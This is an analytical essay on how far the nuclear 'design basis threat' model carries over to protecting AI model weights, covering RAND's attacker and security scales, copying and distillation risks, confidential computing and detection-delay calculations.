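# Where the nuclear design basis threat analogy breaks down for protecting AI model weights

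## What is a design basis threat, and why propose one for AI labs?

A design basis threat (DBT) is the official description of the attackers that a protected nuclear site must be able to defeat, including their numbers, skills, tools and inside help. Regulators use it to decide how much security is enough, because operators cannot prepare for every conceivable attack, and inspectors need to know whom a fence or guard force has to stop before they can judge it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and fuel plants, has had a DBT in its rules since 1979 and requires its licensees to defend against these attackers "with high assurance".

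Some people who want to hold AI developers to a firmer security standard look to this practice as an example for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. In both the nuclear and AI industries, a company owns and guards the asset, but much of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company.

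### The attacker in the US rule

US regulations contain two DBTs, both in title 10, section 73.1 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1). One covers radiological sabotage, a deliberate act against a plant or a transport that could endanger the public by exposing it to radiation (Varnado, *U.S. Design Basis Threat Requirements*, Sandia National Laboratories training presentation, 2011). The other covers the theft or diversion of strategic special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Power reactors generally have to meet the sabotage DBT. Category I fuel cycle facilities, which handle the largest amounts of weapon-usable material, have to meet both, according to the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the rulemaking behind much of the current text.

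The attacker is almost word for word the same in both. The public text names these attributes:

- an assault by force, stealth or deception, with one group at one entry point, several groups at several, groups together with lone individuals, or individuals at separate points
- dedicated attackers with military training, willing to kill or die, who know enough to find the equipment or locations that matter
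- knowledgeable help from inside, whether passive (giving information) or active (opening doors, disabling alarms, joining the violence)
- hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and long-range accuracy
- explosives and incapacitating agents that people can carry by hand
- land and water vehicles to bring people and equipment in
- an internal threat, meaning an insider who acts without any outside attack
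- a vehicle bomb on land or water, possibly timed to coincide with an assault
- a cyber attack.

The NRC added the last entry only in 2007, and its wording in the regulation is as brief as it is here, but an AI developer would put it at the top of the list.

The public text gives no quantities. The NRC keeps the size of the vehicle bomb, the number of attackers and the exact weapons in separate documents, which only cleared people with a need to know may read. During the 2007 rulemaking, several members of the public objected that the undisclosed number of attackers was smaller than the 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001. The NRC rejected the comparison, pointing out that one official US report had counted the attacks as four separate hijackings and another as a single act by four coordinated teams. It said it had weighed both views in a larger statistical analysis. Outsiders therefore know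 what kind of attacker a plant must defeat, but they cannot check whether the chosen quantities are sensible.

In the same document, the NRC called the DBT a composite of features "against which private security forces should reasonably have to defend". This wording is important for the comparison with AI because it means that a DBT defines the limit of a company's duty, rather than the worst attacker imaginable.

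### From threat assessment to approved plan

The fullest public account of how a state arrives at such a description is *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a 2021 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The guide does not bind states, though most of the agency's members draw on its security guidance for their own rules. Its glossary defines a DBT as the attributes of insiders and outsiders who might attempt sabotage or unauthorised removal of material. A site's protection is designed and evaluated against these attributes.

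The government first decides who is responsible for what. Intelligence services, police, the military, the relevant ministries and the nuclear regulator then pool what they know about possible attackers in a national threat assessment. They discard reports they do not find credible. For each remaining adversary, they record, as far as the data allow, its motives, numbers, weapons, funding, technical skills, knowledge of the target and prospects of recruiting an insider. The assessment does not include specific attack scenarios, which come later.

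An authority chosen by the state derives the DBT from this material. It first screens out adversaries who could not cause unacceptable radiological harm and then, with more caution, those who could but seem to have no wish to. The IAEA warns the authority not to drop an adversary just because a site's existing defences would stop it, since the operator might later remove those defences if the DBT did not require them. The authority next sorts the remaining adversaries into types and gives each type a set of attributes that could realistically occur together, because combining the most extreme features of every known group would describe an attacker who does not exist.

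At this stage, the authority takes policy into account. It tends to assume a more capable adversary when intelligence is uncertain or when it wants to stay ahead of a changing threat, and a less capable one when protection is expensive. It also considers public confidence, neighbouring states' concerns and how to divide the work between state and operator. It then tailors the description to particular facilities, takes comments from those affected and settles the final text. Two honest authorities with the same intelligence could produce different DBTs, because the decision depends partly on how much risk a society will accept and who should pay to reduce it.

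The state must also set an upper limit on the design basis threat, because some attackers would be too capable for the operator's guards and budget. The IAEA gives the state the main responsibility for stopping those attackers, but the operator may still have to help, and its contingency plan must be compatible with the state's. In the United States, a separate rule exempts licensees from defending against attacks by enemy states.

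The operator is responsible for defending against threats below the limit. It works with the regulator to derive credible attack scenarios from the DBT. Each scenario specifies the route attackers might take, how long each barrier would delay them, and how likely the sensors are to detect them. The operator then designs a system to defeat these scenarios and submits it in a security plan. The regulator evaluates the design against the DBT and must approve the plan before the facility may run. US licensees also submit contingency plans and training plans for their guards, and Varnado also lists a cyber security plan. Force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attacking team tries to get past the real guards, then test whether the arrangements work in practice. Regular reviews of the threat keep the DBT current.

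The IAEA also describes an alternative to a DBT, which matters for interpreting the AI proposals. A regulator can keep the threat information to itself, design the protective measures centrally and order operators to install them. It bases these measures on what the IAEA calls a representative threat statement, which is less detailed than a DBT and not tailored to a particular site. A DBT is instead used in performance-based regulation, where the operator sees the threat information, chooses the measures and has to show that they work. This approach requires more skill and money from both the regulator and the operator, and the IAEA recommends it where the potential consequences justify the extra assurance.

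### Grading by consequence

Not every gram of nuclear material gets this treatment. Under the graded approach, regulators set stronger protection for assets whose loss would do more harm. In the US rule the theft DBT applies to "formula quantities" of strategic special nuclear material, and Varnado gives the arithmetic. A site holds a formula quantity when this sum reaches 5,000 grams:

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

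Two kilograms of plutonium exactly meet the threshold, since 2.5 × 2,000 is 5,000. So do three kilograms of uranium-235 stored with 800 grams of plutonium. A site with only 1,900 grams of plutonium falls short at 4,750. Each gram of plutonium counts 2.5 times as much as a gram of uranium-235, and adding the materials together prevents an operator from avoiding the rule by holding a little of each. Below the threshold, the Code of Federal Regulations defines two lower grades, material of moderate and of low strategic significance, which also require physical protection.

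This is a convenient kind of threshold. An inspector can weigh the material, and two inspectors will get the same answer.

The IAEA also suggests that states consider a DBT even for less consequential material in three situations: the threat assessment shows someone with a known intention to attack, it shows a highly capable adversary whose intentions are unknown, or the data are too poor to support a confident judgement. The last two are relevant even if one doubts that stolen weights would cause a catastrophe, because they make uncertainty about a capable adversary a reason to consider the more demanding form of regulation.

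### Model weights and RAND's two scales

The closest thing to a DBT in AI is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. It explains why weights deserve special protection and what kinds of attacker might try to steal them.

Nearly everything expensive about building a model goes into its weights. Training them takes huge amounts of computing power, data and algorithmic insights (the methods and know-how of model building). RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of the 2023 generation. A thief who steals the finished weights avoids those costs. To run the model, the thief needs only its architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). According to *AI Security Priorities*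 (2026), many of the restrictions on a deployed model are in the weights or in closely coupled layers, so a thief could also remove them and redistribute the unrestricted version at scale.

RAND also thought weights were easier to defend than the alternatives. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and many colleagues need to know it. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, and most people who work with them never need to read the whole file. The argument does not apply to open-weight models, because guarding a particular copy achieves nothing once the developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

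RAND built two matching scales to define how much protection is enough. Operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) ranks attackers by their resources and abilities, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each category includes the capacities of those below it. Security level (SL1 to SL5) ranks defences by the attacker they could plausibly stop, so a developer at SL3 should withstand an OC3 attacker. OC3 is a broad category in which RAND placed hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals after money to highly resourced state operations.

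RAND's method for building the scales resembles a threat assessment. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and collected 38 ways an attacker might get at weights. Most are digital, but the list also includes bribery, extortion, armed break-in and military takeover. With the experts' help, the researchers scored how feasible each method would be for each category of attacker, from 1 to 5. The scores assume a target with the defences of an average technology company, plus the specific defence the method is meant to overcome. The defence against a method first appears at the lowest security level whose matching attacker scores above 1. For example, if a method is out of reach for OC3 but feasible for OC4, the defence against it first appears in SL4.

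Eight of the 38 methods fit that pattern because they are probably infeasible for the three lower categories but probably feasible for OC4 or OC5. The experts agreed much less about the top two categories than about the rest, and many of those with national security experience told RAND that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scale is therefore least certain for the attackers that worry governments most. Nuclear authorities also have difficulty assessing rare and secretive adversaries, but they can draw on classified intelligence when they set a design basis threat.

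These scales differ from a DBT mainly because no one decides which attacker developers must prepare for. RAND describes five attackers and invites readers to find the one that best fits their concerns, whereas a DBT specifies one attacker that the operator must prepare for. The benchmarks for each security level list specific measures, which also makes them closer to the IAEA's prescriptive approach than to a DBT. If a regulator picked a category of attacker, filled in the details for particular sites and made developers prove that they could defeat it, the result would effectively be a DBT.

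### What AI proposals ask for

No published proposal appears to call for a design basis threat for AI labs by name. Existing security proposals instead specify levels of attacker, some more precisely than others.

The most exact proposal is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from leading AI companies. It defines the attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and can use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The draft is more open than the NRC's rule in that the attacker's headcount and budget are public. Besides weights, it covers research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, inputs that an attacker could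 poison, and outputs that could be used for distillation (training one model on another's answers). Adoption is voluntary. The task force wants labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and of switching it on within six months of deciding to.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the same level and also uses RAND's scale. One of the regulatory options that RAND's researchers have sketched includes an outcome standard that names "sophisticated nation-state actors".

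Developers' own commitments tend to be looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses companies' published safety policies, quotes one developer that cites RAND's report and promises to make theft extremely difficult for "non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". The assessors gave this framework zero per cent for quantitative security thresholds because it had none. The promise includes no headcount, budget or date that anyone could check it against.

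### The case for borrowing the practice

The most immediate attraction of a design basis threat is that it would give AI companies a shared target. In another RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) found that the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft refer to half a dozen different standards and set different thresholds for tightening security. Each company's security team may have good reasons for its choices, but the earlier RAND report warned that one team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own organisation. With a common description of the attacker, companies could keep their different defences and still design them to stop the same threat.

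The argument about duty depends on who bears the loss from a breach. Mitch and colleagues compared seven US regimes that make private organisations protect sensitive data or dangerous assets: those for chemical plants, classified information, defence contractors' data, payment cards, the electricity grid, health records and nuclear power. The bodies that set up these regimes generally believed that the market would not produce adequate security, though the rules for government data were meant to let agencies share it safely with contractors. Nuclear and chemical plants are the clearest cases of market failure. When a breach would hurt the public more than the company, the company has too little reason to pay for preventing it. Competition makes this worse in AI, because a developer that slows down to improve its security may lose ground to one that does not.

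An AI company's interest in its own property justifies spending on security only up to the company's own expected loss. It may well pay for defences against criminals and commercial rivals, but it has much less reason to pay for defences against a state operation of the kind that Thiergart and colleagues describe, since most of the damage would be to national security. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could burden small firms and slow innovation. They also acknowledge the reasonable objection that leading developers already have good reason to guard their weights, which are among their most valuable assets, and the money and talent to do it. Yet the commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* judges that security at frontier companies already lags behind the capabilities of their most advanced internal models.

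A DBT also gives inspectors a standard to test against, and the evidence from other industries that inspection is needed is fairly strong. For years the US health regulator relied mainly on organisations' self-assessments. When it began to audit a sample, it found widespread non-compliance, with many organisations lacking basic safeguards for electronic records. The Department of Defense let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found some without multifactor authentication, a routine protection for logins. Mitch and colleagues conclude from cases like these that self-assessment alone does not ensure compliance. A regulator of frontier AI would at least have few companies to inspect, whereas the health regulator oversees more than a million organisations and at one point had only 60 investigators.

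The comparison supports independent checking more strongly than it supports the nuclear model in particular. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on security performance to say which regime protects best, and they decline to present any of the seven as best practice. They also note that nuclear regulators could point to known dangers, while AI has little record of private security lapses causing great harm to society. A test is only as good as its imitation of the attacker. A mock assault team can stand in for a small armed group, but rehearsing an attack by 1,000 specialists working for years would be expensive.

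### What the practice takes for granted

Nuclear regulators rarely have to defend the assumptions underneath the DBT, because in their industry these mostly hold. They concern the asset, its owner and the attacker:

- To steal the asset, someone has to carry it away, and the owner then has less of it. The IAEA considers a cyber attack alone "very unlikely to be sufficient" for removing nuclear material.
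- Theft takes time. Barriers slow the attackers down, sensors reveal them, and guards can arrive before they finish.
- If material does go missing, measurements and records will show a discrepancy.
- The asset keeps its grade. Five kilograms of uranium-235 will be a formula quantity next year and the year after.
- The owner can restrict and screen the people who get near the asset without crippling the work of the site.
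- The owner answers to a state that can withhold its licence, and the competitors that matter most carry similar costs.
- The attacker is one that a private guard force can reasonably defeat, and the state can and will deal with anyone stronger.

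## What changes when the protected thing can be copied?

Model weights break the first of these assumptions because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so nothing appears to be missing. Each extra copy gives attackers another complete target, and no operation can retrieve leaked weights. It is also less clear that weights are the right thing to guard, since others can obtain a model's abilities without obtaining its weights.

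### Loss without absence

When thieves steal uranium from a fuel plant, the plant has less to process, and weighing the remaining stock can reveal the loss. Copying a set of model weights leaves the developer's file unchanged, and customers and researchers can keep working as before. Inspecting the file won't reveal the theft, so a lab has to look for traces of the copying itself.

Once someone else has a copy of the weights, the developer loses exclusive control over who runs the model and which restrictions apply, though it may not feel the effects for months.

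Copying also changes which thieves count as dangerous. Someone who sells stolen uranium no longer has it, but someone who sells stolen weights can keep a copy and sell it again or post it for anyone to download. The first step in deriving a DBT, screening out adversaries who could not cause unacceptable harm, is therefore much riskier for weights. A hacker who steals a model to show off may have no harmful use for it, but once the hacker publishes it, people with worse intentions and more computing power can use it. An authority writing a DBT for weights would have to include some attackers purely because they are able to steal the weights.

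### Every copy is a complete target

A nuclear operator can limit the damage from one theft by dividing its material among several sites. Suppose an operator owns 100 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, and each site it uses has a 1% chance per year of a theft that takes everything there. With a single site, the operator has a 1% chance per year of losing all 100 kg. If it moves 5 kg to each of 20 sites, one theft takes only 5 kg.

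By the IAEA's rule of thumb, a bomb becomes possible with 25 kg of uranium-235 in this form, so the thieves would have to succeed at five sites. If thefts at different sites are independent, the chance of five or more in a year is about one in 730,000.

Now replace the uranium with the weights of one model. Each site needs the whole file to run it, so the thieves have to succeed only once:

chance of losing the model = 1 − (1 − 0.01)^20 = 1 − 0.818 ≈ 18%

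| | One site | 20 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Most that one theft of uranium yields | 100 kg | 5 kg |
| Yearly chance of losing 25 kg or more | 1% | about 1 in 730,000 |
| Most that one theft of weights yields | the whole model | the whole model |
| Yearly chance of losing the model | 1% | about 18% |

The company loses an average of 1 kg of uranium a year under either arrangement, but splitting the material trades a small chance of disaster for a larger chance of a minor loss. Weights do not allow this trade, because whoever gets into any site gets everything. To bring the yearly risk across 20 sites back to 1%, the company would have to cut the chance of theft at each site from 1% to about 0.05%.

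The 18% figure depends on the sites failing independently. Real sites often run the same software, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to enter all of them. In the extreme case where all 20 sites fail together or not at all, the chance of losing the model falls back to 1%, while the chance of losing all 100 kg of uranium rises back to 1%. Shared flaws remove the benefit of dividing material, but for weights they only reduce the risk that extra copies add. A single weak site can also keep the overall risk high. If 19 sites reduce their yearly risk to 0.1% and the last one stays at 5%, the chance of losing the model is still almost 7%, and attackers who can choose their target will go to the weak site.

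A model may have many more than twenty copies. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a model with 229 billion parameters on four Nvidia B200 chips. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 of these chips could hold 2,500 copies. The copies would share a building and its guards, so they would not add 2,500 independent risks, but each would pass through the memory of a host machine. Asad and Grunseid point out that, without special protection, the weights sit there unencrypted, and anyone with enough control over the machine can read them.

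A developer could try to keep different parts of a model at different sites so that, as with nuclear material, a thief who broke into one site would get only part of the total. The parts would have to exchange data for every token the model produced, which would make the model very slow if the sites were far apart. Splitting the weights this way might be tolerable for a backup in storage, but hardly for a model that serves customers.

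The graded approach also needs a different unit for model weights. The US formula counts the grams at a site, so an operator could spread 100 kg of uranium-235 evenly over 21 sites and keep each one below the 5,000-gram threshold. For weights, the grade has to be assigned to the model and apply in full wherever a usable copy exists, including backups, test servers and rented cloud machines.

### No recovery after a leak

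The IAEA expects states to prevent theft and also to be able to locate missing or stolen material quickly and, where appropriate, recover it. Recovery works because the material is in only one place at a time, so the thieves lose it when the police take it back. The thieves also need time to turn it into a weapon. Recovery can fail, but when it succeeds, officials can confirm it by weighing what they have found.

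Police who seize a server holding stolen weights learn only that one copy was there. The thief may have sold another or put one on a drive abroad, and even a thief who wanted to cooperate could not prove that no other copies exist. The developer also cannot cancel the weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card, because an ordinary copy runs on the thief's own machines without contacting the developer.

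The time between theft and use is also shorter. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that whoever holds a frontier model's weight file immediately has a working capability.

After a theft, a developer can still limit the damage by fixing the vulnerability, warning the government and helping to prosecute the thief, and it may eventually build a better model that makes the stolen one less valuable. None of these steps restores exclusive control of the weights. Nuclear security can rely partly on recovering stolen material, so protecting weights depends more on preventing theft. If a theft of weights and a theft of nuclear material would do equal harm, a regulator has reason to require a lower chance of theft for the weights.

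### Taking the abilities without the file

Guarding fissile material protects most of the capability to build a bomb. The basic physics has been public for decades, but plutonium and highly enriched uranium remain very hard to produce, and nobody can build a nuclear weapon without one of them. Buying a reactor's electricity brings a customer no closer to owning its fuel.

A customer can use a model's answers to get closer to owning a similar model. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of prompts to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer never accesses the weights or breaks into a server, and each request can look like ordinary customer use to the provider.

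US agencies now treat distillation as a major route for losing AI capabilities. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies traced the activity back to at least late 2024 and counted billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. They alleged that Moonshot had trained its Kimi models using 18 US models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

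The alleged methods have little in common with an assault on a guarded site. The companies spread their requests over many accounts and providers so that no single one would see the whole pattern. Some requests went directly to the developers' own interfaces and others through cloud companies or resellers that hide information about the user. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists the three remedies that the agencies recommended:

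- detect distillation campaigns and act against them
- make targeted changes to models' responses
- share intelligence between organisations.

None of these protects the weights. A lab could reach SL5, RAND's highest security level, and still have its model's abilities copied through the access it sells. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues reflects this gap by covering outputs too.

The agencies' case is an accusation, not a court finding. TechRadar reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington denied similar charges earlier in the year. CyberScoop notes that AI companies also distil models for legitimate purposes, and that the American developers themselves face lawsuits over their training material. The advisory describes violations of the developers' terms of use, not intrusions into their computers.

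It is also hard to say how much ability distillation transfers. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, said that distillation let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Such models may still be considerably weaker. A distilled model learns from the answers its developer collected, and it may do much worse on tasks those answers don't cover.

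A thief with the weights gets the original model, including abilities the developer has blocked for customers. Outsiders also cannot distil a model that the developer has never released. Guarding weights therefore still protects a lot, especially for unreleased models. But after release it protects only part of the capability, and that part shrinks as rivals collect more of the model's answers or publish comparable open-weight models.

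### Know-how that fits in a conversation

A rival can also steal algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define these to include better architectures, better ways of choosing training data, methods for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it more cheaply. Their report cites an estimate that such progress halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A year of progress at that rate is nearly equivalent to tripling the supply of chips.

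Model weights have some protection because they are so large, but insights can range from tens of thousands of lines of code to a few sentences. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that even an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. RAND's report found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

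RAND applied the method it had used for weights to these insights. Its researchers identified 44 attack routes in nine categories, and 20 experts judged how feasible different attacks would be for each class of attacker. The experts rated routes that exploit people, including careless talk, as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. The panel was small, and its ratings are judgements not based on a count of actual thefts. Still, the finding makes sense because a guard or firewall cannot stop an employee from explaining an idea.

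The report sets out five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), matched to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. The first two mostly require good ordinary security. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, programmes to detect insiders and separated networks. At ISL4 and ISL5, staff would work in isolated facilities, undergo government-style vetting and accept limits on travel and communication. The main principle throughout is compartmentalisation, or limiting how many people and machines hold complete information about any important technique.

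These levels are in addition to the protection for weights. A company could choose SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights if it judged the weights to be at greater risk. A single DBT for the whole lab would hide this choice, because stealing a large file and getting a researcher to talk may require quite different skills.

Stolen insights are also less immediately useful than stolen weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. An adversary that learned the technique before its publication would not have gained a working model, but with its own chips, data and engineers, it could have improved every model it trained afterwards. DeepSeek said it spent only $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of one model, but the report cites analysts who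 put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A thief without such resources could still sell the insight to someone who has them.

### How the nuclear field guards its own secrets

Nuclear programmes also have assets that can be copied, and they protect these under rules separate from the DBT. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act treats information about weapon design and the production of fissile material as Restricted Data. People need a government clearance and a work-related reason to see it. The NRC's DBT is in the part of the federal code on physical protection. Other parts cover clearances and classified information, and they determine who may learn a secret.

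The case of Klaus Fuchs shows why the second regime exists. Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, worked from 1944 to 1946 at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. His work required him to know the plutonium bomb's design, and in 1945 he passed a description of it to Soviet intelligence through a courier. Los Alamos lost no plutonium, and its scientists still had the design. A larger guard force would not have stopped him, because he was authorized to be there.

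The Soviet Union tested a bomb closely modelled on the American one in August 1949. Fuchs confessed the following January. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, but punishing him could not get the design back.

Even with Fuchs's information, Soviet engineers still had to obtain uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium from its fuel to make a bomb. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved them a year or two. His information resembled an algorithmic insight, which only helps someone who has the means to use it. Weights combine the awkward properties of both nuclear assets, because a thief can copy them as easily as a document, yet they are much closer to a finished product than a bomb design is.

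For this reason, a developer that borrowed only the DBT would copy half of the nuclear system. Some proposals draw on the other half. *AI Security Priorities*, for example, suggests adapting government clearances for AI labs. One version would extend national security clearances to researchers in sensitive roles, and another would borrow selected checks, such as those for links to foreign intelligence services, without a formal clearance.

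Fuchs is a warning here too, since British officials had cleared him. Deciding what to classify would also be harder, because many AI techniques have harmless or valuable uses, private companies invent most of them, and AI researchers have long published their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately leave open which insights deserve protection and which would do more good if shared.

### A thief still needs chips and skill

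One objection is that a stolen file does nothing by itself. The thief also needs suitable chips, electricity and engineers, much as the Soviet Union still needed uranium after stealing bomb designs. If those resources are scarce enough, copying matters less than it seems.

Running a model requires fairly little hardware. Each B200 chip in Asad and Grunseid's tests had 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a model with a two-terabyte file would need at least 11 chips to hold the weights, plus some memory for the computation. That is expensive for an amateur, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent that many, and a state certainly could. Public software for serving models exists, although engineers might have to modify it for an unfamiliar model design.

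Computing power matters much more for what the thief can do next. A dozen chips may be enough for a small team to use a model. Serving millions of people, running huge numbers of copies in parallel or training a successor takes far more chips. A shortage of chips limits the scale of misuse without preventing it. Some harmful uses, such as getting help with a particular cyberattack or weapon, need little scale.

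Nobody can take back a stolen copy of model weights, so the nearest substitute for recovery is controlling access to the chips needed to run it. Defense One reports that advocacy groups have asked the White House to do more to stop Chinese companies from importing advanced chips. Such controls could slow a state that had stolen weights, but they would do little if a thief published the file, because some of the people who downloaded it would already have the hardware.

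### Binding the weights to hardware

The more ambitious response is to make a copied file useless. A developer can encrypt its weights and release the key only to approved chips. Before receiving the key, the hardware must produce a signed record of the software it has loaded, a step called attestation. It then decrypts and runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, an area that the computer's owner and operating system cannot read. A thief who copied the file from storage would get only scrambled data. If the protection held everywhere, running the model would again depend on a physical object that is hard to copy.

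Part of this technology is already sold as confidential computing, and the slowdown it causes is no longer a strong objection. Asad and Grunseid compared the same machine with the protection on and off. A well-configured system lost about 1–3% of its speed when answering requests, and training on eight chips slowed by 10–13%. Poorly configured systems lost 30–40%. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but they held everything except the protection constant in each comparison.

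They did not test whether the protection stops an attacker. They assumed that it does and measured its price.

The evidence on security is less encouraging. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted even in the chip's memory, but *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding models from thieves, contradicts this. It reports that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips restrict access to the memory but leave the weights there unencrypted, because decrypting them at every step would be too slow. This account is more specific and gives an engineering reason, so it is probably safer to plan around. Whether the memory is encrypted matters a great deal if an attacker can open the machine and probe its parts, but little if the attacker has only taken over the operating system.

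The whole approach is vulnerable to physical attack. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, designers have tended to give up resistance to physical attacks in return for very low overhead. Users then have to trust the cloud company to keep intruders away from the hardware, so encryption that was supposed to replace physical security still depends on it.

Manufacturers are extending the protected area. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, encrypts the connections across an entire rack of 72 graphics chips and 36 processors, according to VentureBeat. TechInformed reported that partners would offer it from the second half of the year. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI among the companies already using the previous generation to protect proprietary models on customers' premises. These signs of commercial adoption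 do not show that the hardware would survive an attack by a state.

*AI Security Priorities* says that current confidential computing systems are not designed to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries, and proposes a secure weight module instead. The module would store the weights and perform all the computation inside a tamper-resistant case, with no general-purpose software and only a narrow interface to the outside. It remains a proposal, and the specialists consulted for the paper ranked it eighth in importance among AI security priorities, with confidential computing fourth. Labs cannot yet use ordinary confidential computing throughout their work either, since most efforts focus on running finished models, while training also produces valuable intermediate copies.

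Good hardware might cut the yearly risk at each site in the 20-site example from 1% to 0.05%, which would bring the total risk across all sites back to about 1%. But an attacker would still need to extract the weights from only one machine to get an ordinary file, tied to no chip and as easy to copy as before. Customers could also still distil the model, because it has to give them answers they can read.

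## Does the detect, delay and respond calculation still work?

Guards at a nuclear site can still defeat attackers who get through the fence, as long as an alarm goes off early enough for the guards to reach them before they finish. Security engineers call this timely detection. Regulators can check the calculation, which compares the time the attackers still need after the alarm with the time the guards take to arrive.

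An AI lab can do a similar calculation for a thief who copies weights over a network. The delay comes from the size of the file and a cap on outgoing data, instead of from walls and doors. The calculation works only if the cap holds and the copy has to pass through it, but attackers can defeat the cap or take the copy out by another route.

### The calculation at a nuclear site

The standard formula comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Matter (2007), in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a chapter for Sandia's international training course, gives it as:

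system effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation

Interruption means that, before the attackers finish, enough guards arrive to make them stop and fight. Neutralisation means that the guards then kill the attackers or force them to surrender or flee.

To find the probability of interruption, an analyst lists the attackers' steps and works backwards to the critical detection point. This is the last point at which an alarm would give the guards enough time to respond before the attackers finish. The probability of interruption is the chance of at least one alarm up to that point.

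Oak Ridge National Laboratory's training module *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology* includes an illustrative theft that takes 130 seconds. The guards need 50 seconds to respond.

| Step | Time taken | Time left afterwards | Would an alarm here be in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the site perimeter | 30 s | 100 s | yes |
| Enter the building | 25 s | 75 s | yes |
| Break into the storage room | 25 s | 50 s | only just, if at all |
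| Open containers and gather material | 15 s | 35 s | no |
| Leave the building | 15 s | 20 s | no |
| Cross back over the perimeter | 20 s | 0 s | no |

Delay helps only if it comes after an alarm. In another of Oak Ridge's examples, a raid takes 155 seconds and the guards need 140 to arrive. The attackers use a ladder to climb over the fence sensors, so the first reliable alarm is at the building door, with 100 seconds left, and the guards arrive 40 seconds too late. The suggested upgrades include cameras to confirm the alarm and restraints on the two containers, which take 30 seconds each to cut. An alarm at the door then leaves 160 seconds, so the same guards arrive with 20 seconds to spare, whereas an extra minute of climbing would not have helped because it would have come before the first alarm.

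The second half of the formula, the guards' chance of winning, can matter just as much. In a sabotage example by Snell (2014), also at Sandia, the guards have a 71% chance of interrupting the attack. Ten guards facing seven attackers then have a 90% chance of winning, so the system's effectiveness is 0.71 × 0.9, or 64%. With only four guards, the chance of winning falls to 6%, and even perfect detection cannot raise the system's effectiveness above 6%. Analysts repeat the calculation for every route into the site and judge the whole site by the weakest route.

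Practitioners don't treat the product as exact. Matter calls the quick method, which models the two probabilities separately and multiplies them, "now-discredited", and keeps it for teaching. In practice, analysts build a detailed attack scenario and test it with simulations and exercises. They still compare how long the attackers need with how long the guards need, and this comparison is the part an AI lab could borrow.

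### Turning file size into delay

RAND assumed that the large size of model weights would make theft easier to monitor or prevent. An egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a system in a given time, turns this size into delay:

copying time = file size ÷ egress limit

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes. Copying it at 10 gigabits per second takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. At 1 megabit per second, it takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

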